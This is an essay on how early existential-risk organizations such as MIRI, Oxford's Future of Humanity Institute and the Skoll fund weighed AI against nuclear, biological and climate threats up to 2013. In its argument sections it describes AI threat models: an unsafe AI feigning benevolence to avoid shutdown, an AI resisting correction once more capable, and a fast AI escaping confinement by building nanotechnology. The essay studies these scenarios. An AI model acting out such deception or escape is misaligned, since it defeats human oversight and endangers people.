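# How early catastrophic risk organizations weighed AI against nuclear, biological and climate threats, to 2013

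## The organizations and the question that divided them

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would severely harm humanity worldwide, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a large asteroid impact. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Specialists had studied most of these dangers separately for decades. Between 2000 and 2013, a handful of small organizations began to treat the dangers as a single subject, but they disagreed about which to address first.

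The Singularity Institute, an American nonprofit, focused on artificial intelligence from the start. It studied superintelligence, a machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in practically every field, and hoped for what it called Friendly AI, a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity. An AI-first priority is the view that reducing risk from advanced AI should come before work on other catastrophes. Its defenders argued, among other things, that humanity could recover from most disasters but perhaps not from one caused by advanced AI.

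Most of the other organizations had an all-hazards mandate, meaning that they covered several kinds of catastrophe without deciding in advance which should take priority. Some people working under such mandates still concluded that AI should come first. Carl Shulman was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied AI alongside nuclear war and other catastrophic risks. In *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), published by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, he rated the existential risk from AI above that from nuclear war and other catastrophes.

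Historians of the field have tended to stress what the early groups had in common. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres divide the history of existential risk studies into three waves and trace the earliest to a transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. That outlook fits the Singularity Institute well but hardly fits the Skoll Global Threats Fund, a philanthropy that worked on climate change and pandemics.

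### Competing definitions

The terms "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" had no settled meaning in 2013. Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, distinguished two common uses of "existential risk" in GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013*. The narrow use covers threats that could kill every human being. The wide use, which Baum attributed to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers events that could greatly diminish what humanity and its descendants go on to accomplish. A disaster that left survivors with no prospect of rebuilding would count as existential only in the wide use.

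"Global catastrophic risk" was an even looser term. Baum told GiveWell that many people used it to mean roughly what Bostrom meant by existential risk. Other definitions also included events like the Second World War, which did enormous damage but didn't much alter humanity's very long-run development. Shulman said some people applied the term to financial crises and to disasters that kill many people but only a small percentage of humanity, while stricter definitions required a threat that could kill a large portion of humanity or disrupt industrial civilization. He reserved "existential" for catastrophes that end humanity's existence or permanently and drastically disrupt its potential, which is close to Bostrom's use.

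The Second World War was a global catastrophe under the loosest definition that Shulman reported, and a doubtful case under the strict one, but it was not an existential catastrophe under any of them. Existential catastrophes differ in that they curtail the possibility of recovery and further development, as Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*. Shulman added that most global catastrophic risks are far more likely to cause severe harm than to destroy civilization permanently.

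Funders also drew the boundary in different places. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a short survey that grew out of the two GiveWell conversations, covers anything bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards up to extinction. The Skoll fund preferred the term "global threat". Devex's *Skoll Global Threats Fund* defines this as a threat that could kill or debilitate very large numbers of people or cause significant economic or social dislocation, and that no country can solve alone. This definition does not require a lasting effect on civilization. Two organizations could therefore both claim to work on worldwide catastrophe but share very little subject matter.

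The field's membership was just as loosely defined. Shulman's list of organizations that identified with existential risk included the Singularity Institute, by then under a new name, but not the Lifeboat Foundation. Baum's list of organizations working across catastrophic risks included the Lifeboat Foundation and the Skoll fund but not the Singularity Institute. Only the Oxford institute, the Cambridge centre and Baum's own institute appear on both. The two men were answering slightly different questions, but relying on either list alone would give a different picture of the field.

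### Seven organizations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, according to its *Strategic Plan* (2011). The institute began as a project to build advanced AI and only later turned to guarding against its dangers. In 2001, Yudkowsky announced the institute's new status as a public charity in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* and gave its long-term purpose as designing and teaching the "seed AI" that would grow into the first transhuman intelligence. The tax filings quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* show the shift. Until 2006 the stated purpose was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. The 2007 wording put safety and stability first and added the aim of fostering a research community. From 2010 to 2012 the filings also contained a general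 clause about improving humanity's chances of "surviving future technological advances".

By August 2011 the Singularity Institute's mission was "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", and it described itself as the only organization dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), because Singularity University had bought its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two organizations' names were easy to confuse. MIRI (2013) told its supporters that its mission had not changed.

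Eric Klien, who ran a web hosting company, set up the Lifeboat Foundation in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*. The undated mission statement in Lifeboat Foundation's *FAQ* is to encourage scientific progress while helping humanity survive existential risks and the misuse of powerful technologies, including genetic engineering, nanotechnology and "robotics/AI". Monoskop's *Lifeboat Foundation* wrongly gives 2009 as the founding year, since the foundation was already announcing programs in August 2006.

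Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. It studied big-picture questions for humanity, from the worst dangers to the range of possible futures, according to *The misfit prodigy*, a retrospective written after the institute closed in April 2024. Sources differ on the founding date. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh give 2003, but the institute's closing statement gave its age as 19 years, which points to 2005. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* also gives 2005.

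Jeff Skoll, the first president of eBay, created the Skoll Global Threats Fund. NonProfit PRO's *Dr. Larry Brilliant Joins Jeff Skoll to Combat Global Challenges* (2009) carries the April 2009 announcement, which used the fund's original name, the Skoll Urgent Threats Fund. Larry Brilliant, its president, had previously run Google's philanthropic arm. He said the name was later changed to stress the worldwide catastrophes that these threats could cause. The fund set out to confront threats "imperiling humanity" by seeking solutions and building alliances in five areas: climate change, pandemics, water scarcity, nuclear proliferation and conflict in the Middle East. It was legally separate from the better-known Skoll Foundation, which supported it until the fund closed at the end of 2017.

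Baum and Tony Barrett met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for people who study risk, and in 2011 they founded a think tank, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Its current stated mission is to develop the best ways to confront humanity's gravest threats, and it aims to connect academic work with the needs of decision-makers in government and industry.

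Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. CSER's *About us* quotes their aim as "to steer a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" toward securing humanity's long-term future. Timelines puts the launch in 2013. The difference is understandable, since the centre was founded well before it had researchers. Shulman still described it as "in development" in September 2013, and its first postdoctoral staff arrived only in September 2015.

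Also in 2012, the Swedish investor Laszlo Szombatfalvy gave 500 million kronor to create the Global Challenges Foundation. According to the foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*, it aimed to spread knowledge of the most pressing global risks and encourage discussion of better and fairer ways for the world community to manage them. Szombatfalvy thought the biggest threats came from the world's inability to deal with them together, so the foundation treated international decision-making as a concern in its own right.

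### Money and staff, 2011 to 2013

Open Philanthropy estimated that the organizations working on catastrophic risk in general had combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. The Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI were the largest, at about $1.1 million each. By comparison, governments spent billions of dollars a year on nuclear weapons risks alone, Shulman told GiveWell.

The Oxford figure covered all costs, including university overhead and conferences, and paid for the equivalent of 12 full-time staff. The $1.1 million figure for MIRI is approximate. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, which compiles the organization's tax filings, shows expenses of $0.96 million in 2011, $1.31 million in 2012 and $0.70 million in 2013, an average of about $1 million. Revenue reached $1.72 million in 2013, so a shortage of money does not explain that year's drop in spending. A more likely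 cause is that MIRI had just handed over the Singularity Summit and its training courses in rational thinking.

The Cambridge centre had a board of directors and one employee, whom it shared with the Future of Humanity Institute, and was applying for grants to hire more. Its prominence came from its founders and the university's name, and Baum told GiveWell that the centre had been using both to gather important people and attract attention. Open Philanthropy understood that Baum's own institute, the Lifeboat Foundation and the Global Challenges Foundation in Sweden all had smaller annual budgets than the Oxford institute or MIRI. The Swedish foundation still had substantial resources, because Szombatfalvy's founding gift was worth roughly $75 million at the exchange rate of the time.

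The Skoll fund was much larger, with an initial budget of $100 million to cover grants, advocacy and administration for its first three to five years. In 2011 it made grants of roughly $10 million, more than four times the combined yearly budgets of the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. This compares grants with running costs, and the years do not quite match, but no plausible correction would close the gap. By September 2013 the fund had 13 staff, four of them working on pandemics, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Jennifer Olsen on September 23, 2013* (2013). Olsen, who managed the pandemic work, described pandemics and climate change as the fund's most developed areas.

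The best-funded of the seven organizations did not list AI among its subjects. The one that put AI first had about as much money as the Oxford institute that studied the full range of risks. GiveWell had no firm view on whether money was better spent on particular risks or across all of them.

### Three meanings of "broad"

An organization can be broad in the hazards it names, the hazards it compares, or the hazards it spends money on. Sorting these organizations into one narrow body and six broad ones hides these differences.

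Naming a threat takes the least effort. In August 2006 the Lifeboat Foundation announced four programs, BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats, and 11 more that it planned, ranging from a shield against asteroids to a shield against antimatter, as KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006) reported. No other organization came close to naming as many, but the list of 15 programs doesn't show how much effort antimatter deserved compared with viruses. Similarly, AI is missing from the Skoll fund's five areas, but the list alone doesn't show that anyone at the fund had considered AI and decided against including it.

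Comparing hazards means asking which of them most needs the next dollar or the next researcher. Baum called this cross-cutting research and told GiveWell that there was little of it in 2013. He thought more was worth trying, though he was not sure it would prove worthwhile. Even a single risk was hard to estimate. Baum, Barrett and their colleague Kelly Hostetler had studied the probability of nuclear war between the United States and Russia in detail, and their estimates for a given year still ranged over several orders of magnitude. An organization that puts AI first still has to make the comparison, because it is claiming that AI should take priority over every other risk. The Singularity Institute's 2011 plan included estimating the level of AI risk but had no matching task for nuclear or biological risk.

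Spending often followed a different pattern from either. The Skoll fund named five threats, but its first two grants were $1 million to the Ploughshares Fund for nuclear disarmament and $200,000 to J Street for peace between Israelis and Palestinians. By 2011 most of its grant money was going to climate change. Some spending was on cross-cutting measures, which help against several catastrophes. Grain stores and bunkers are examples, and the fund's disease detection systems would pick up either a natural outbreak or a deliberate attack. Shulman told GiveWell that academic grants often required Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to shift its work toward the funders' interests and away from its core agenda.

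The Singularity Institute spread its spending more widely than its reputation suggested. Its priorities for 2011 and 2012 included the Singularity Summit, outreach to people interested in rationality, and books on rational thinking that Yudkowsky was to finish before returning to Friendly AI research. It defended these as ways to find donors and recruits for its main work. The institute, by then renamed MIRI, did not announce "a singular focus on research" until 2013, after it had sold the Summit and a separate organization had taken over the rationality training.

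## The argument for putting artificial intelligence first

No single text of the period gives every step of the case for an AI-first priority. Yudkowsky wrote the fullest version in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which he had finished in draft by August 2006. A much shorter version came from Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which the Singularity Institute issued as a quick introduction. An important step, about the order in which humanity should develop dangerous technologies, comes from Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*. Together these texts yield an argument with six premises:

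1. Superintelligence is possible this century.
2. Its default goals would not be safe.
3. Nobody could undo a failure.
4. A friendly AI would help to remove the other risks.
5. Very few people work on the problem.
6. A small group can make a difference now.

If superintelligence is possible, unsafe by default and irreversible, then AI is an existential risk. Nuclear war or an engineered virus might be one too, but AI stands out because success with it would supposedly help with everything else. The last two premises concern neglectedness (how little work a problem receives relative to its importance) and tractability (how much additional work would reduce it).

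The argument rests on a value judgment. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb he called "maxipok": maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) presented the rule as a strong guide to action for people with utilitarian concerns. Maxipok favors no particular hazard, so someone who accepts it still needs the six premises to conclude that AI should come first.

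### 1. Superintelligence is possible this century

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how machines might overtake people quickly. A machine clever enough to improve its own design would produce a cleverer machine, which would find further improvements, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

The Singularity Institute built its case on Good's idea but did not claim to know when a machine with human-level intelligence would arrive. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to build such a machine, so they could not be confident of seeing one within a few decades. But they could not rule it out, because researchers now had better algorithms, faster hardware, enormous datasets, larger industry budgets and new findings from neuroscience. The fuller web version, MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, includes a disclaimer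 that the institute did not forecast any particular date.

Critics could point to the field's record of failed promises. The 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which contains the first recorded use of the phrase "artificial intelligence", promised that ten men working for two months would make a significant advance on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement. Yudkowsky agreed that such promises had embarrassed the field, but he thought that experts could also be too pessimistic. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine", and in 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. The example shows that a confident dismissal can be proved wrong within a decade, but not whether AI in 2006 resembled nuclear physics in 1933 or one of the many technologies that stayed out of reach.

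Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, treated artificial intelligence as a severe danger in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He wrote that "superintelligent robots" might kill people, put them in zoos or enslave them, according to the Mises Institute's *Posner's Catastrophes and Ours*. He seems to have reached the subject independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as MIRI noted in a 2013 post that Timelines quotes. But he devoted most of the book, and its main policy proposals, to four other dangers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Thinking about the indeterminate* lists them as asteroid strikes, abrupt climate change, pandemics caused by bioterrorism, and runaway reactions.

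Readers disagreed about how much Posner had offered on AI. The MIRI post said he discussed it "at some length", while the blogger Peter was disappointed at how little there was in his otherwise favorable review, *Catastrophe* (2005). Both descriptions could be fair, since a discussion of some length can still be a small part of a 322-page book. The way Posner divided his attention fits the view that AI is a severe but distant danger that calls only for research for now.

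Posner's view is close to the Singularity Institute's, since nearly everything the institute proposed in 2010 was also research. They disagreed mainly about urgency. Yudkowsky argued that technological revolutions usually arrive without much warning and that foundational research on AI safety would take years. If that research takes longer than the warning period, it has to begin before the danger looks close. Posner's approach is sensible only if society will see superintelligence coming early enough to prepare for it.

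### 2. Its default goals would not be safe

The Singularity Institute worried that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people, not that it would resent them. It might use the scarce resources people need to survive for other purposes. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the example of AIs that harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy because doing so serves their goals better than supporting human life. They added that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because its makers would otherwise shut it down before it could achieve its goals. Good behavior in early testing would then be weak evidence of safety.

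Bostrom had given the example of an AI that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The AI works as designed, but its designers have mistaken a subgoal for their ultimate goal.

Yudkowsky (2006) argued more generally that designers are unlikely to give an AI safe goals by accident, because safe goals are a small fraction of the possible ones. Human minds are much alike because they share an evolutionary history, so people expect other minds to be humanlike too. The range of possible AI designs is vastly wider, and he wrote that two AIs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He warned against any blanket prediction about what "AIs" will do, including that they will attack.

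He divided failures into two kinds. In a technical failure, the code does not do what its programmers think it does. In a philosophical failure, the code works but the programmers chose the wrong goal, for example by programming in their favorite political system. In a similar example from the 2010 paper, an AI with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

The most specific objection came from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001 he had proposed that machines learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that designers then build in this happiness as the machines' basic goal. Yudkowsky compared the plan to a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network passed its tests but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because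 the tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days. By the same logic, a superintelligence trained on smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

Hibbard replied that the tank analogy does not apply to reinforcement learning in general. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its actions, whereas the tank network only sorted a fixed set of photographs. He had also replaced the 2001 plan with one in which people's expressions of agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness.

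Continuing correction does answer the tank story as told, but it is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky's broader point about changing circumstances. While an AI is less capable than its programmers, it can get smiles only by doing things that people like, and the programmers can correct it when it errs. Once it is far more capable, it has other ways to produce smiles and may be able to resist correction. Yudkowsky also rejected the hope that a clever enough AI would realize what its makers had meant. An AI might understand their intention perfectly well, but it would act on it only if its code already gave it that goal.

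The premise is most convincing as a warning against carelessness, since an intelligent system does not automatically have good goals. It does not establish how hard good goals are to instill, and nobody in 2010 had a system on which to test this.

### 3. Nobody could undo a failure

Bostrom argued that existential risks of any kind cannot be managed by learning from accidents, as engineers normally do, because nobody gets a second attempt. The argument for putting AI first adds a claim about speed, and some of its defenders also held that an AI catastrophe was more likely than other catastrophes to be permanent.

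Yudkowsky used Fermi's reactor to explain how quickly an AI might improve itself. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split other atoms. If each split causes fewer than one further split on average, the reaction dies out. If it causes one or more, the reaction sustains itself. Similarly, if each improvement an AI makes to its own code leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, one initial improvement leads to about 1,670 in total (1 divided by 0.0006) before the process stops. If the average is 1.0006, the process has no such limit. A tiny difference in the AI's ability could therefore produce an enormous difference in the outcome, even if researchers had been making slow and steady progress.

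Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that progress could slow because the easiest improvements come first and later ones get harder. They still expected fast growth, for two reasons. By the time someone wrote the right software, there might be enough cheap hardware to run many copies at high speed. Humans are also probably nowhere near the upper limit of intelligence, since they are merely the first species able to build a technological civilization. An AI might then reach superintelligence before researchers and policymakers could develop adequate safety measures.

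Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, was the most persistent critic on this point. He and Yudkowsky debated it on a blog in late 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson doubted that one project could suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world. He expected progress to come from many contributors and to spread among them, as it does in the wider economy. If he was right, a faulty AI would face competitors of similar ability, and people would have time to correct mistakes.

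Yudkowsky did not claim to be certain that AI would make a sudden jump, but he argued in the chapter that failing to prepare for one would be the worse error. If people prepare for a jump and AI develops slowly, they have solved a harder problem than they needed to, and they can adapt. If they prepare for slow development and a jump occurs, their plan fails completely and there is no time for another. He concluded that the first AI to cross the threshold must be friendly, and that people should plan on that basis.

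The reasoning holds for someone who has already decided to work on AI and is choosing a strategy. It is less persuasive as a reason to put AI first, because it leaves out what else the same people could have done. If AI develops slowly, they will have spent years preparing for a jump when they could have worked on pandemics or nuclear weapons.

Another objection was that a fast mind confined to a computer can do little harm, because it can act only as quickly as the people and machines that carry out its orders. Yudkowsky replied that it would look for faster tools. He calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would get through a year of thought every 31 seconds, or some 19,500 years in a week. He imagined it using that week to build molecular nanotechnology, machines that assemble things atom by atom, starting from proteins ordered from ordinary suppliers. He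 called this only one imaginable path and cautioned that each added detail makes a story less probable. The premise depends on some such shortcut existing, though not necessarily this one.

### 4. A friendly AI would help to remove the other risks

The case for putting AI first depended on the premise that a safe AI could help reduce the other risks, so that work on AI was also indirect work on all the rest. Without that premise, AI was one serious danger among several. Yudkowsky put this point in his title, which described AI as a "positive and negative factor". He feared that people who underestimated intelligence would overlook both the danger and their best hope of survival. MIRI argued that human ingenuity limits progress on eradicating disease and averting nuclear war, and that a safe AI would supply more ingenuity.

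#### The order it assumes

Bostrom thought it nearly impossible to ban a technology with large commercial potential, but possible to influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, and called this "differential technological development." In biology, for instance, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted to delay the development of biological weapons as long as possible.

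Bostrom included superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would reduce other risks. His main example was nanotechnology. He expected destructive self-replicating machines to be easier to build than defenses against them, which would leave a period of vulnerability. A superintelligence would shorten that period, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. As the main exception, he allowed that it might be better for nanotechnology to come first if copying human minds into computers was the safer route to superintelligence, because nanotechnology would make such copying much easier.

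Yudkowsky reached the same ordering and added another reason. He argued that nanotechnology would produce extremely powerful computers, which would help people build AI by brute force, without understanding it, but would not help them make it friendly. Even if people handled nanotechnology perfectly, they might then lose everything to a careless AI project.

A little algebra, which neither of them used, makes the assumptions visible. Let *a* be the probability that the arrival of superintelligence ends in existential catastrophe. Let *n* be the same probability for nanotechnology if humanity faces it unaided, and *m* the lower probability if a friendly AI is there to help. The chance of surviving both is:

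- AI first: (1 − *a*) × (1 − *m*)
- nanotechnology first: (1 − *n*) × (1 − *a*)

Since *m* is smaller than *n*, it is better to put AI first for any value of *a* short of certain disaster. The argument could therefore appeal to people who thought AI extremely dangerous, because if humanity must take the risk anyway, it might as well do so when success does the most good.

The result depends on *a* being the same in both orders. If, for illustration, *a* is 30%, *n* is 20% and *m* is 2%, AI first gives a 69% chance of survival and nanotechnology first gives 56%. But if getting AI first means hurrying, *a* may rise because researchers have had less time to work on safety. With these figures, AI first loses its advantage once the risk from early AI exceeds about 43%. Yudkowsky's point about powerful computers favors AI first, since it implies that AI would be more dangerous after nanotechnology.

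A later analysis, *Differential technological development*, also reached no firm conclusion. In its simple model, faster AI progress could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks, but the result was highly sensitive to parameters that are very hard to estimate, and other plausible values reversed it.

"AI first" can mean that superintelligence should arrive soon, as Bostrom wrote in 2002, or that research on making AI friendly should come before other research, which was the Singularity Institute's practical recommendation. Anyone who thinks that safety research needs a long time has good reason to accept the second view and reject the first.

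#### If the order is reversed

If nanotechnology arrives first, humanity has to survive it without help from a superintelligence, so work on direct defenses and international control becomes urgent. The AI problem also remains, probably in a harder form. Research on friendly AI would still be valuable for reducing the risk from AI and any other remaining risks, but not the risk from nanotechnology.

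Nuclear and biological weapons already existed before 2000, when there was no friendly AI, so a nuclear or biological catastrophe could come first. This is the most damaging objection to the premise. If such a catastrophe has a 0.2% chance of happening in any year and a friendly AI is 50 years away, the chance of a catastrophe before the AI arrives is about 10%. Friendly AI research would reduce that chance only if it made the AI arrive sooner.

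Bostrom's own rankings gave this objection some support, since they do not suggest that he thought AI was far more dangerous than everything else. As a basis for discussion, he listed the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, in rough order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity lives third. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He also included flawed superintelligence among the futures in which advanced civilization survives but realizes only a small part of what would have been desirable, so he gave it more weight overall than fourth place suggests.

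Yudkowsky replied with a longer-term argument. If a species faces some chance of nuclear war every year, he reasoned, it will eventually suffer one, however careful it is. He thought humanity might last another decade or century with its present mixture of wisdom and foolishness, but not another million years. In his view, only minds smarter than human ones could bring every risk close to zero, so humanity would have to confront the AI problem sooner or later. He called AI "probably the single most dangerous risk we face" but also saw it as the way out of these dangers.

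This argument explains why civilization might eventually need a friendly AI, but not why the next dollar should go to AI when that money could help civilization survive until then. Bostrom did not draw that conclusion. In the same paper he recommended more money for mapping asteroids, monitoring disease and stockpiling antidotes, and he called nuclear war a well-recognized priority. The premise is strongest for dangers further off than superintelligence and weakest for those that already exist, which were the main focus of several organizations with broader mandates.

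#### Smarter people as an alternative

Some readers asked whether people should enhance human minds first and leave AI to their wiser successors. Yudkowsky had considered working on enhancement at the start of his career, but decided that biology would be too slow, and that a civilization able to scan and upgrade a brain would already have more than enough computing power to build an AI. He compared the plan to enlarging a bird to the size of a 747 when it would be easier to build the 747. He was not very confident in this view, and said he might switch jobs if someone found a method of enhancement that was easier, safer and powerful enough. But he refused to suspend work on AI while waiting for one, because the wait would be fatal if AI arrived first.

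### 5. Very few people work on the problem

Yudkowsky reported that, as of January 2006, he could find no major works on the catastrophic risks of AI. He found mostly short, nontechnical papers whose only major reference in common was Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The main exception he noted was a widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which had a section on the ethics and risks of AI and called for more research soon.

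Yudkowsky attributed AI researchers' silence about the danger to their field's history, not to a judgment that there was little to worry about. After decades of broken promises, researchers had learned not to talk about human-level AI at all, and anyone who discussed how to make such a machine safe seemed to be boasting that they could build one. He admitted that he was speculating from personal conversations. His explanation is plausible, and it means that the silence was poor evidence either way, because it did not come from researchers examining the danger and dismissing it.

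A more serious difficulty is that AI was not the only neglected subject. Bostrom complained that there was more scholarly work on the life habits of the dung fly than on existential risks of any kind. He thought a million dollars could make a vast difference to existential risk research but very little to world peace. That is a good argument for funding a small field ahead of a large one, and it favors AI over nuclear disarmament, but not over nanotechnology or studies that compare all the risks. In *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*, Bostrom likewise named a broad category, human-made risks and particularly new technologies, as the right primary focus.

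### 6. A small group can make a difference now

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. Some plans need everyone, and he considered those hopeless. Others need a majority, which means decades of political work. A few need only one capable group. If the first superintelligence determines the future, it is enough for one team to build a friendly one before anyone else builds an unfriendly one. The technical task is extremely difficult, but he thought raising a hundred million dollars was vastly easier than changing world politics.

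The premise that a single careful team could determine the outcome depends on AI developing quickly. If Hanson was right and many groups develop AI gradually, no single team could do so. Yudkowsky answered that slow development would give a careful team's methods time to spread, since most researchers do not want to build a harmful AI.

In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that the Singularity Institute was too small to do all the necessary research and said they hoped only to start it. They also acknowledged that reducing the risk would get easier as advanced AI came closer, which seems like a reason to wait. They therefore favored work whose benefits would accumulate, including theories of how an AI could modify itself while keeping the same goals, studies of brain emulation, models of how AI might develop, and better methods of forecasting and international cooperation.

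Some critics thought the central task was impossible because any powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove the constraints its makers had imposed. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to change its goals would not necessarily have a reason to. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently does not want people to die, and an AI with good goals would have the same reason to keep them. It might still change them by mistake, but he noted that chip designers use machine-checked proofs to verify processors with 155 million transistors. Perhaps an AI could check its own modifications in a similar way. He returned to the dispute in a May 2008 blog post, which *[SEQ RERUN] A Premature Word on AI* summarizes as a response to Hanson, the AI researcher Roger Schank and others who doubted that the problem could be solved.

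Yudkowsky was more worried by the objection that, even if friendly AI mattered, people in 2006 knew so little that any attempt would fail or produce what he called "anti-science". He thought this "worth worrying about". He believed that the necessary knowledge already existed but was scattered across decision theory, evolutionary psychology, probability theory and other fields, with no course of study that combined them. He also cited research suggesting that nobody does outstanding work in a field without about ten years of effort, and concluded that people who would be urgently needed later had to start training immediately.

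Yudkowsky wanted considerably more money for friendly AI than the field had, mainly as multi-year grants for young researchers who were already interested, but nothing on the scale of a Manhattan Project. He predicted that if the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant, and the result would be a mess of false solutions. On this account, AI could deserve the first few million dollars of a philanthropist's budget without deserving most of it. A large donor such as the Skoll fund could have accepted all six premises and gone on spending nearly all its money on pandemics and climate change.

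Donors who agreed that some group should do this work still had to decide whether the Singularity Institute was the right one. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell pressed this question in 2012.

### What progress up to 2026 changes

The claim that superintelligence is possible this century is far easier to defend in December 2026 than it was in 2010. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and they do a growing share of AI research. Posner's apparent judgment that addressing the danger could wait now looks mistaken, and even the Singularity Institute's caution about "the next few decades" looks excessive.

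Faster AI progress affects the argument about order because it shortens both the time during which a nuclear or biological catastrophe could come before a friendly AI and the time available for making AI friendly. The type of AI matters too. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which Yudkowsky singled out in 2006 as too opaque for his purposes. His "nightmare scenario" was a world where AI techniques were powerful and mature, but building a friendly AI would mean starting again.

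AI risk is less neglected than it was, more because of increased money and attention than technical progress. Timelines records a single grant of $55 million in 2019 for a new center working on AI safety and other security risks, about fifty times MIRI's yearly budget before 2014. Greater AI capability alone does not settle whether a superintelligence would have unsafe goals by default, whether a failure would be permanent, or whether a friendly AI would rid the world of nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

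## How the ranking changes between mass death and extinction

People who agree on how likely each catastrophe is can still disagree about which should come first, because they care about different outcomes. In a survey taken at an Oxford conference in 2008, the typical respondent thought nuclear war was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people before 2100, and AI five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. An organization could cite these figures to justify working on nuclear weapons if it wanted to prevent mass death, or on AI if it wanted to prevent extinction.

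### Parfit's two wars

The best-known argument for treating extinction as a special case comes from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in the closing pages of his book *Reasons and Persons*. He compared three outcomes:

1. peace
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
3. a nuclear war that kills 100%

Parfit thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. He believed the second difference was very much greater.

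His reason was how much history might still lie ahead. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If those billion years were a single day, 5,000 years of civilization would take up less than half a second. A war that killed 99% of people in 1984 would have left about 48 million survivors, whose descendants could have lived on for the rest of the Earth's habitable period.

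Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would count all the happiness that extinction would prevent. The second group cares little about the sum but values science, art and progress toward a just world. They would regret losing humanity's highest achievements, which probably lie in the future.

The utilitarian version assumes that the world is better if more happy people come to exist, which many philosophers reject. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, argues that a world where a couple has a third child is exactly as good as one where they do not, other things being equal. On this view, future people who never exist are no loss, and the 100% war is worse mainly because it also kills the last 1% of people. Parfit admitted that he had not found a satisfactory theory of how the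 number of future people and the quality of their lives should count.

Roberts was replying to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who had applied similar reasoning to Cold War policy. People then debated whether it was better to be "red than dead", meaning whether Soviet domination was preferable to nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that this comparison left out the effects of nuclear war on future generations, perhaps its most important fault.

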